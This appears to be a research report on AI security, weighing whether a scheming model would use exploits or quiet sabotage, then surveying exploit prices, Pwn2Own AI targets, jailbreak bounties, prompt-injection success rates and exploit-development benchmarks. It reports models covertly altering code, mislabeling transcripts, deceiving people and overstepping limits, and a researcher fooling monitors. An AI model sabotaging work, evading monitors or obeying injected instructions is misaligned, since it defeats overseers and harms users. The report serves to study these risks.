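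In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt ranks rogue deployments inside the developer's own data center first among the dangers. He places them above a model stealing its own weights because a stolen copy would probably have much less computing power and no privileged access to the company. He also expects that a model could breach the company's most important security rules in a few actions, whereas most other kinds of harm would require it to behave badly many times.

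Some evidence also suggests that AI models are better suited to finding a flaw in code than to outwitting a careful reviewer. For a report on risks inside AI companies, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, including finding security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries.

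But an exploit needs stealth too, because it can leave traces in logs, and a developer who finds them has much better evidence of misalignment than one who finds poor work. Shlegeris explains that catching a model attempting something catastrophic is informative because an aligned model almost certainly wouldn't try it. By contrast, if the model's code has one security flaw in every 3,000 lines, nobody knows whether an aligned model would have written fewer.

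A scheming model also can't freely practice its attack. Outside attackers can often practice on their own copy of a program, while Shlegeris notes that insiders have less chance to learn by trial and error. An exploit the model has never tested would presumably be less reliable than the verified ones in *Aftershock*. The model may also misjudge its chances of success, or find that the apparent weakness is one the developer planted as a test.

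A scheming model could also be caught while planning. METR had a researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a company that reads this reasoning has a good chance of seeing a plan before the model acts on it.

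Finally, a schemer may not need an exploit, because a model asked to do safety research could do it badly without breaking any technical rule. Greenblatt ranks getting useful, unsabotaged work out of AIs second only to preventing rogue deployments inside the company. He would rank it first at a developer with little will to spend on safety, where preventing rogue deployments might be infeasible. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, published in July 2026, models covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so we can't infer much from them about how often this would happen in real use, but the models did interfere with the work they had been given.

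Poor work has drawbacks for a scheming model too. Developers who notice insecure code will stop giving the model security work, whether or not they suspect sabotage. Training that rewards the right answer can also correct a deliberate mistake, even if nobody knows it was deliberate.

Neither argument settles whether a scheming model would choose exploits or quiet sabotage. The case for exploits is most convincing for harms that a few actions could cause, and the case for sabotage where the model's ordinary work matters and is hard to check. Greenblatt therefore argues that defenders should sometimes block suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them if a few actions could do great harm, but can usually review slower kinds of harm afterwards. A reader of his post objected that harm from a few actions isn't always fast. A single batch of bad training data could misalign the next generation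 of models, yet the developer would have plenty of time to find it before using it.

### Evidence from current models

Anthropic's own assessments are mostly reassuring about skilled, covert attacks. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the evidence on Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance against harms that require long, highly reliable work while avoiding detection, and weaker reassurance against other harms. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may be better at covert action, or more aware of being tested, than it believes.

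METR, which is independent of the companies, was less reassuring. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Even before the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

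METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks a rule to complete its current task isn't waiting for a better opportunity, so the fear of losing a later chance gives it little reason to hold back.

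## What exploit buyers, contests and bounties pay

In 2026 the hacking contest Pwn2Own offered $40,000, the same as the invented price in the earlier example, for a working attack on the gateway LiteLLM. It offered the same amount for several other AI products and five times as much for Microsoft's email server. Some brokers advertise millions of dollars for a way into an iPhone. Prices depend partly on how hard a flaw is to find, how many people are selling one and what the buyer means to do with it, so they don't reliably rank what attackers want.

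### What makes an exploit expensive

Brokers buy zero-days and typically resell them to government agencies or private organizations without telling the software's maker. According to SecurityWeek, some of these exploits end up in commercial spyware. Software makers pay bug bounties for flaws in their own products so they can fix them. The Zero Day Initiative, which belongs to the security company TrendAI and organizes Pwn2Own, buys flaws in other companies' products and reports them to the makers. Criminals also trade exploits on forums.

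Secrecy accounts for much of the difference in what these buyers pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* explains that brokers pay more than the Zero Day Initiative because a secret exploit stays usable.

Exclusivity also raises an exploit's price, since every additional owner makes it more likely that someone will notice the exploit in use. In April 2026 a seller on the dark web asked $17,000 for sole rights to an iPhone exploit and $900 to $3,000 for a shared copy, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The asking price is so far below what brokers offer that the exploit may not have worked as described. Still, the seller evidently thought buyers might pay about six to nineteen times as much for sole rights as for a shared copy.

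Buyers also want an exploit that works reliably and will last. The same seller advertised 95% stability. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unofficial compilation of court records, leaks and price lists, the spyware company Hacking Team bought a Flash exploit in 2013 for $45,000, paying half up front and the rest in two monthly installments. Paying in installments presumably gave the company some protection if a patch arrived early.

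The Zero Day Initiative has no fixed price list for its everyday purchases. TrendAI says it considers how widely people use the product, how serious the flaw is, whether it affects the default settings and whether the attacker has to trick someone. Attacks that work remotely and need nothing from the victim usually earn the most.

Buyers can also value the same flaw very differently. In 2007 the security researcher Charlie Miller was selling a zero-day in the Linux kernel. One US agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

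### Broker offers and recorded sales

Phone exploits have the highest advertised prices. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million to $7 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an iPhone through a message without the owner touching anything, according to price lists that TrendAI surveyed in early 2026. ForkLog, a news site, reports the same maximum. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised up to $20 million. Its chief executive told reporters at the time that his competitors were probably paying more than they advertised and hadn't updated their lists. He may have been right about Crowdfense, whose published maximum was $3 million then and has since more than doubled.

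These prices are offers, and the few recorded sales were for much less. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defense contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million in total, or about $162,500 each. The $20 million offer may still have been real, because it was for the complete takeover of a phone and the stolen exploits may have been much less valuable. But sellers often accept less than they ask. Hacking Team bargained one Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000, and an Adobe Reader exploit from $100,000 to $80,500. One of the larger payments on record is the $900,000 the FBI paid in 2016 for a way past the passcode of a single model of iPhone.

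An exploit sold as exclusive may still spread to others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit chain that several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. In another case, CyberScoop reported, Google's researchers saw signs of a market for "second hand" zero-days. A work-averse attacker could easily avoid developing a new exploit by buying an old one, presumably for far less than the prices on a broker's list.

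Comparing broker prices with contest prizes gives some idea of how much buyers will pay for secrecy. TrendAI calculated that brokers pay roughly 20 to 40 times as much as Pwn2Own for phone exploits, but only about two to five times as much for home router exploits. The phone attacks in that comparison differ somewhat. Pwn2Own's 2026 prize was for taking over an iPhone through its browser or a short-range radio connection, and Crowdfense offers less for a browser attack than for one that needs no action by the owner. The table uses the closest matches.

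| Target | Pwn2Own prize, 2026 | Crowdfense offer | Offer ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, through the browser | $300,000 | $2.5–3.5 million | 8–12 |
| Linux, from an ordinary account to full control | $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| Windows, from an ordinary account to full control | $30,000 | $100,000 | 3.3 |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 | $500,000 | 3.3 |
| Microsoft SharePoint | $100,000 | $250,000 | 2.5 |
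| Microsoft Exchange | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |

Even these matches are imperfect, since Crowdfense's buyers of iPhone exploits want deeper control of the phone than the contest requires. But the ratio between broker prices and contest prizes varies so much between products that a prize is a poor guide to what a broker would pay.

None of the Crowdfense prices that TrendAI reproduced is for an exploit of an AI product. Brokers' clients may not want such exploits yet, or may find them easy enough to develop themselves. Pwn2Own is the best source of public prices for exploits of AI scaffolding.

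### Pwn2Own Berlin, May 2026

At Pwn2Own, researchers attack fully patched products on stage. Each entrant gets three ten-minute attempts, so an exploit has to be fairly reliable to win. At the 2026 Berlin contest, researchers earned $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The next table compares the AI products with some of the ordinary software.

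| Target | What it is | Prize offered | Highest payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange | Email server | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| VMware ESXi | Runs many virtual machines on one server | $150,000 plus a $50,000 bonus | $200,000 |
| LiteLLM | Gateway | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on the user's own computer | $40,000 | $40,000 |
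| Ollama | Runs models on the user's own computer | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| Cursor | Coding agent | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Windows 11 | From an ordinary account to full control | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Red Hat Linux | From an ordinary account to full control | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Childs (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that the Claude Code team's prize was reduced because the team used a flaw Anthropic already knew about. The Ollama exploit also included a known flaw, so the lower payouts for these two products don't mean that the organizers thought them easier to attack. The contest also pays less to later entrants who attack the same product. One team got $40,000 for LiteLLM, and another that compromised it the same day with known flaws got $8,000.

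The price difference between AI products and ordinary software also depends on which ordinary software is compared. Exchange and ESXi carried some of the largest prizes in the contest. Codex and LiteLLM carried larger prizes than taking full control of Windows or Red Hat Linux, but the Windows and Linux attacks are less useful on their own because the attacker must already have an account on the machine.

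Prizes are also a poor measure of difficulty. The winning attack on Exchange combined three flaws and earned $200,000, while one on LM Studio combined five and earned $40,000. A winning attack on Codex needed only one flaw. The number of flaws is a crude measure of effort, since a single flaw can take months to find, but these results suggest that the organizers weren't simply paying for effort. According to TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the organizers kept the biggest prizes for operating systems, browsers and hypervisors (software such as ESXi that runs virtual machines) because flaws in these have the greatest impact.

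Sponsors also influence prizes. Childs (2026) wrote in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that Amazon's co-sponsorship of the contest let the organizers increase the reward for Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine software, to $100,000. The increase came from the sponsorship, not from Firecracker becoming harder to attack or more attractive to criminals.

The number of entrants gives better evidence about supply. Five teams attacked Codex and four attacked Claude Code, and teams that attacked the same product found similar flaws. The contest ran out of time slots for the first time, so the organizers turned some researchers away. A buyer that gets more offers than it can handle is probably paying more than it needs to, at least for some products.

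The next contest, in Ireland in October 2026, supports this interpretation. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) announced a limit of 80 entries and restricted most places to researchers who had already earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative. The organizers brought back several of the AI targets because of the enthusiasm in Berlin, and kept the prizes for LiteLLM, Codex and Claude Code at $40,000. Researchers exploited both Codex and LiteLLM on the first day (Muncaster, 2026, *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*). The contest paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days in all (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*).

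The same contest offered $300,000 for remotely taking over an iPhone 17, and nobody entered. *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (Antipov, 2026) reports that three teams attacked Google's Pixel 10, which carried the same prize, on the last day. Anyone with a working iPhone exploit could hope for millions from a broker, so $300,000 may have been too little. The organizers had no trouble finding people to attack AI products for $40,000.

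### Where the contest draws the line on manipulation

In the Zero Day Initiative's contest, an entry against a coding agent had to start from something the contestant controlled and the agent would read, such as a web page or a code repository. Prompt injection attacks start the same way. The entry also had to run the contestant's code outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. The contest excluded jailbreaks that didn't cross a security boundary, so contestants earned nothing for getting an agent to write something forbidden.

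The Berlin rules apparently allowed contestants to manipulate the model and then use a flaw in the scaffolding to escape the sandbox. For Ireland, the Zero Day Initiative ruled out prompts that coerce a model into malicious actions, and said that any prompt in an entry should work whichever model the agent used. These changes made the coding-agent category much closer to a pure test of scaffolding, while the prizes stayed at $40,000.

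Even the Berlin winners seem to have mainly exploited the scaffolding. TrendAI says the attacks on AI products succeeded because the products accepted input from an outside tool or service without checking that it was safe. Its staff saw only some of the demonstrations, so the pattern may not hold for all of them.

The Berlin contest did offer one prize for misusing an AI assistant. A contestant who took over a Microsoft Office application could earn another $50,000 by using Microsoft's Copilot to steal data or carry out at least two unauthorized actions. This bonus was larger than the prize for Codex. But the contestant already had to be running code on the victim's machine, so the bonus is better evidence of how much damage an assistant's access can do than of what it costs to manipulate one from outside.

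### Bounties for manipulating models

AI developers pay for manipulation of their models through their own bounties, with rewards ranging from a few thousand dollars to more than the contest prizes for scaffolding. OpenAI has raised its reward for a *universal jailbreak* of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 from $25,000 to $50,000, compared with the $40,000 Pwn2Own offered for OpenAI's coding agent. To qualify, a jailbreak must get the model to answer all of OpenAI's biological safety questions.

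This doesn't mean that manipulating a model is generally worth more than breaking its scaffolding. A universal jailbreak has to defeat some of the developer's strongest safeguards, and OpenAI wants to know about one because of the harm biological weapons could do. A thief who wants a company's agent to forward the company's invoices doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

Prompt injection against agents is closer to what that thief would do, and OpenAI has a separate bounty for it. The bounty covers attacks in which an outsider's text can "reliably" hijack a victim's agent. It pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and includes Codex. In both the bounty and the contest, an attacker can start by planting content for Codex to read, but the contest prize is more than five times as high.

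Part of that difference comes from the way OpenAI sorts reports. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the $7,500 program accepts problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and staff can move reports between it and the company's ordinary security bounty. If an injection led to a serious breach of the scaffolding, OpenAI might well reward it under the security bounty. Pwn2Own also requires the attacker to escape the sandbox, and it pays the full prize only to the first winner. OpenAI therefore appears to offer less for control of an agent's behavior alone than Pwn2Own offers for control of the machine it runs on.

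Anthropic's earlier bounties suggest how much work people will do for these rewards. In one program, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model protected by classifiers (separate models that check for forbidden content). The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. If one of them had won the maximum, the group would have averaged at most $5 an hour.

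A later public challenge attracted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People also take part for reasons other than money, such as curiosity or reputation, so a bounty can be far below the cost of the labor needed to win it.

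Jailbreaks are also harder to price than software flaws. Some unlock only minor misbehavior, while others make a model much more dangerous, and Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Buyers of software exploits can specify the result they want, such as running their own code on a fully patched server. This is much harder to do for a jailbreak that works only some of the time.

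All of these rewards come from developers who want to fix their models. A criminal would value a jailbreak by how much money it could make, and might have no use for one that unlocks answers about biology. Someone who only wants free use of a model may not need a jailbreak, since a key stolen from a gateway would give them access.

### From price to preference

Attackers often prefer cheap methods, so a low price can be a reason to expect more attacks. Exploits for firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a company's network are an example. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet device, a small fraction of the price of a phone exploit. TrendAI, which describes such exploits as "affordable enough to burn, valuable enough to win", found that state-backed hackers favored these devices as a way in and had used a single exploit against hundreds of victims.

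TrendAI concludes that edge devices are underpriced for the access they provide. That may be true, but prices can also stay low because flaws are easy to find and widely sold. Either way, the buyer benefits. An attacker who can make $300,000 from an exploit keeps $260,000 if it costs $40,000, but only $100,000 if it costs $200,000. A gateway offers similarly broad access, so a $40,000 prize is not evidence that attackers will ignore it.

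The prices do make the numbers in the earlier example more realistic. If brokers paid the same premium for AI scaffolding as they do for the servers and operating systems in the first table, an exploit with a $40,000 contest prize would cost a criminal between $50,000 and $200,000. If each failed manipulation had a 10% chance of ending the criminal's access, the exploit would become more profitable than manipulation at the fifth target if it cost $50,000, and at the eighteenth if it cost $200,000. With a 1% chance, it would take 36 or 144 targets. For a criminal who had to buy at those prices, the exploit would therefore be the more profitable choice only if the product was popular or well monitored.

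Many criminals won't have to pay that much, because AI is making flaws easier to find. TrendAI found that most contestants in Berlin used AI agents to develop their attacks. Across the industry, monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, according to Google figures reported by Muncaster. Flaws under real attack also increased, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. But separate research cited in the same article found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws AI discovered. Finding more flaws evidently doesn't lead to a matching number of attacks, perhaps because criminals already have more exploits than they can turn into money.

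A glut of vulnerability reports can also distort prices. In early October 2026, Muncaster's magazine reported that Google had suspended its bounty for open-source software because of AI vulnerability reports. Google then paid nothing for flaws in that software, though they were no less useful to an attacker.

The easiest attacks, such as trying a factory password, have no market price because attackers don't need to buy anything to carry them out. Many Ollama servers on the internet are open to tampering, according to TrendAI, and many copies of the AI database Chroma need no credentials, so an attacker can get into them without an exploit. The same is true of manipulating a model, since someone who can write a convincing prompt injection in an afternoon has no reason to buy one. If prompt injections sold for very little, that could mean that they rarely work or that everyone can write their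 own.

For a scheming model, the prices are at best a rough guide to how much skilled human work an attack requires. The model doesn't have to buy anything, and its strengths may be quite different from those of the people who enter contests. It also can't sell a spare exploit, so brokers' payments wouldn't influence which flaws it looks for.

A price for the result, regardless of method, would be more informative about the choice between routes. Leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, list prices of $10,000 to $75,000 for a compromised email inbox, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. A contractor paid this way has an incentive to use the cheapest method that works. If the inbox belonged to a company whose AI agent could read the mail, the contractor could break into the server or manipulate the agent for the same fee.

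## Controlled tests of how often each kind of attack works

The price of an attack is weak evidence of how often it works. Researchers can measure the success rate directly by attacking systems they control and counting the successes. They have run many such tests of attempts to manipulate models and, more recently, of AI agents that develop exploits. The results depend heavily on the test setup. In one case, a better-trained attacker raised the success rate against Claude Opus 5 from under 3% to 91% on the same 40 tasks.

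### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 AI models on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in 44 settings. Contestants had to make it break a stated rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, and that every model failed repeatedly in every setting.

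Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report 12.7% because they divided the successes by the number of user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. Both figures are correct, but quoting either without its denominator could mislead readers by a factor of almost four.

Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in content the agent would read, compared with 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This is a concern for companies because a criminal usually can't chat with a company's internal agent but can often send it an email. However, contestants could choose which method to use in which setting, so part of the difference may come from their choices.

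Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. The models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules after a single try, depending on the model, and most broke nearly all of them after ten tries. An attacker with a collection like this can keep using whatever already works, like the work-averse criminals that Allodi and colleagues described. Some of the attacks needed hardly any rewording, and one of these worked in a third to more than half of the settings on each of five models. Manipulation can therefore have some of the economies of scale of an exploit for popular software.

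In the contest, more capable models were not reliably harder to manipulate. But the models tested are now old, and some newer ones resist replayed attacks far better.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

People who invent a defense often test it against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks chosen and tuned to beat each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

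Two of the defenses try to make the user's instructions stand out from everything else the model reads. Standard attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these defenses and 178 on the other.

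Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure the least effort an attack would take. Their figures therefore apply to an attacker with ample time and computing power. They found gradient methods slow and unreliable against language models, with one well-known method using 256,000 queries to tune about 20 tokens, and they recommend methods that work on the text itself. This is consistent with the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers don't bother with gradients, although the alternative in these tests was sometimes another algorithm that needed a lot of computing power.

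A low success rate from replaying old attacks is weak evidence that a system is secure unless someone has also tried new attacks designed for it.

### From one attempt to two hundred

AI developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 prompt injections in 37 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with fifteen. Against Fable 5.1, the rates were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest.

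These are replayed attacks, and the choice of attacks matters. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The model's rate more than doubled after Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic changed the setup to send some requests to an older model, as its products do.

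Older models could be much easier to manipulate. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. The success rate rose to 78.6% when attackers had up to 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

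The next table compares rates like these with the rates expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The coding results come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models. The *probes* are an added safeguard that checks tool call results for hidden instructions.

| Model and test | Single attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
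|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.39% | 27.5% after 200 | 54% |
| Opus 5, coding, without probes | 2.68% | 67.5% after 200 | 99.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

Repetition helps attackers a great deal in every row. An attack that works on one attempt in 250 can still succeed in more than a quarter of scenarios if the attacker has 200 tries. But repetition always helps less than if attempts were independent, because some scenarios are much easier than others. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. An attacker who has already failed many times against one agent may therefore do better to try another company's agent. A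 defender who looks only at the average may miss the one task that an attacker can exploit reliably.

Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without probes, the share of coding attack attempts that succeeded rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The probes reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it would face. A real attacker rarely knows the target that well, and 200 attempts would give the victim many chances to notice. The test didn't measure whether anyone would notice, which depends on the company.

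The Fable 5.1 results also show that scaffolding can affect how easy a model is to manipulate. When a safety classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came through the older model and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Because the classifier chose which requests to send to the older model, the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways. The fallback also made no visible difference on the Gray Swan benchmark. Still, a company that tested only the new model could have badly underestimated the risk to its product.

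Anthropic's best result was for agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts per scenario. They succeeded in none once Anthropic turned on both the probes and a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The attacks had been developed against an older model, so the result is good evidence that the defenses stop reused attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who studies them. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test.

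### Hours of work for a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for some kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives what appear to be the underlying times, 10 minutes and 7 hours. The AISI team that Davies leads has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

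The effort also depends on what the attacker wants. According to Davies, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, but getting other harmful content took only 10 minutes. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A model's general capability predicted only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance, which agrees with what Zou and colleagues found for agents. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards.

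In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. This took seven hours the previous year, but the team asked for different things, so the similar times are not good evidence that progress had stopped.

A harder goal can take much longer. For the Fable 5.1 system card, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to produce working exploits for publicly documented flaws. Fable 5.1 alone produced none. In four sessions, the contractor obtained an exploit by using a second, less capable model for critical steps.

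These times complicate the earlier contrast between an exploit that an attacker develops once and manipulation that the attacker repeats for each target. An attacker who spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak can also reuse it with very little effort until the developer blocks it. Seven hours of expert work still costs much less than the exploits that Pwn2Own and the brokers buy. But an attacker who wants a company's data also needs access to an agent that can reach that data.

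### The cost of turning a flaw into an exploit

An attacker who finds a software flaw may at first only be able to crash the program, and then has to turn that crash into control of the machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can do this with 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser), and 193 in the Linux kernel.

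Each agent received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret value. A second AI agent then checked whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. In the main test, the researchers turned off the AI companies' safety filters and the standard defenses that make such flaws harder to exploit.

Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the assigned flaws (17.5%), and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13.4%). The table also shows how often each model got the secret by any means, including through another flaw. The last column gives the estimated cost of the whole run divided by the number of assigned flaws exploited.

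| Model | Exploited the assigned flaw | Got the secret by any means | Average cost per task | Cost per successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | $9.02 | $675 |

An attacker would care more about the second column of results than the first, because breaking in through a different flaw is still a successful attack. Insisting on the assigned flaw, as Wang and colleagues did, makes the models easier to compare and helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. In some runs, the agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another.

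GPT-5.5 cost more per task than GPT-5.4 but succeeded so much more often that each exploit cost about 40% less. Standard defenses raised the cost per exploit. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with those defenses on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. GPT-5.5's original run cost almost $1,500 for each of those 21 exploits, not counting the cost of the repeat. That is close to the under $2,000 that lucavauda reported for a Linux kernel exploit by Mythos Preview. It is also far below the $40,000 in the earlier invented example, but ExploitGym gave the agents the flaw, whereas an attacker might have to pay to find one.

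Most of that money was spent on failed attempts. GPT-5.5's 120 successful tasks cost an average of $22.99 each, which adds up to less than a tenth of the total. An attacker can't easily avoid spending money on failures, because it is hard to know in advance which flaws can be exploited. Nobody has working exploits for every flaw in ExploitGym, and some may be impossible to exploit. Giving up early saves money but can reduce the number of successes. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped after labeling a flaw unexploitable, and it finished with only seven successes, fewer than the older Opus 4.6.

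Running an agent for longer can produce more exploits, and so can using several models. Mythos Preview, when given six hours, was still producing new exploits well after two hours, but Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. In the standard runs, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. All the runs together, including the longer ones, produced exploits for 239 flaws. Wang and colleagues gave each agent only one attempt per task, so their success rates are probably lower than what a determined attacker could achieve with the same models.

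A finished exploit can still be very reliable. *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese version of an Anthropic post on measuring exploit development, reports that Mythos Preview built an exploit for one V8 flaw that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploit worked only some of the time. The 17.5% in ExploitGym measures how often an attempt to develop an exploit succeeds, while the 80% or more for most of the kernel exploits in *Aftershock* measures how often a finished exploit works when used.

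Exploits have an advantage that success rates don't capture. The attacker can usually fail in private, on their own copy of the software, and approach the victim only with something that works. Someone who wants to manipulate a company's agent can practice on the same public model, but usually won't have the company's instructions, tools and filters, so more of their failures will happen where the company could notice them.

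Ordinary users also can't get this kind of help from GPT-5.5 just by asking. With OpenAI's default filters on, none of its attempts made any progress towards an exploit, and the filters stopped 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. A criminal who wants such a model to write exploits may have to jailbreak it first, so an attack on a company's scaffolding can begin with manipulating another company's model.

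### One model, success rates from 2% to 98%

Models improved quickly at developing exploits during 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model. ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards, as did ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploit development, and that older benchmarks partly hid the jump because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum.

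By September, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which also beat its predecessor on a slightly smaller version of ExploitGym. In three other exploit tests that Anthropic ran, the model's success rate depended mostly on how much help it had at the start.

| Test | What the model received | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of known crashes, without the browser's main sandbox | 245 of 250 trials (98%) |
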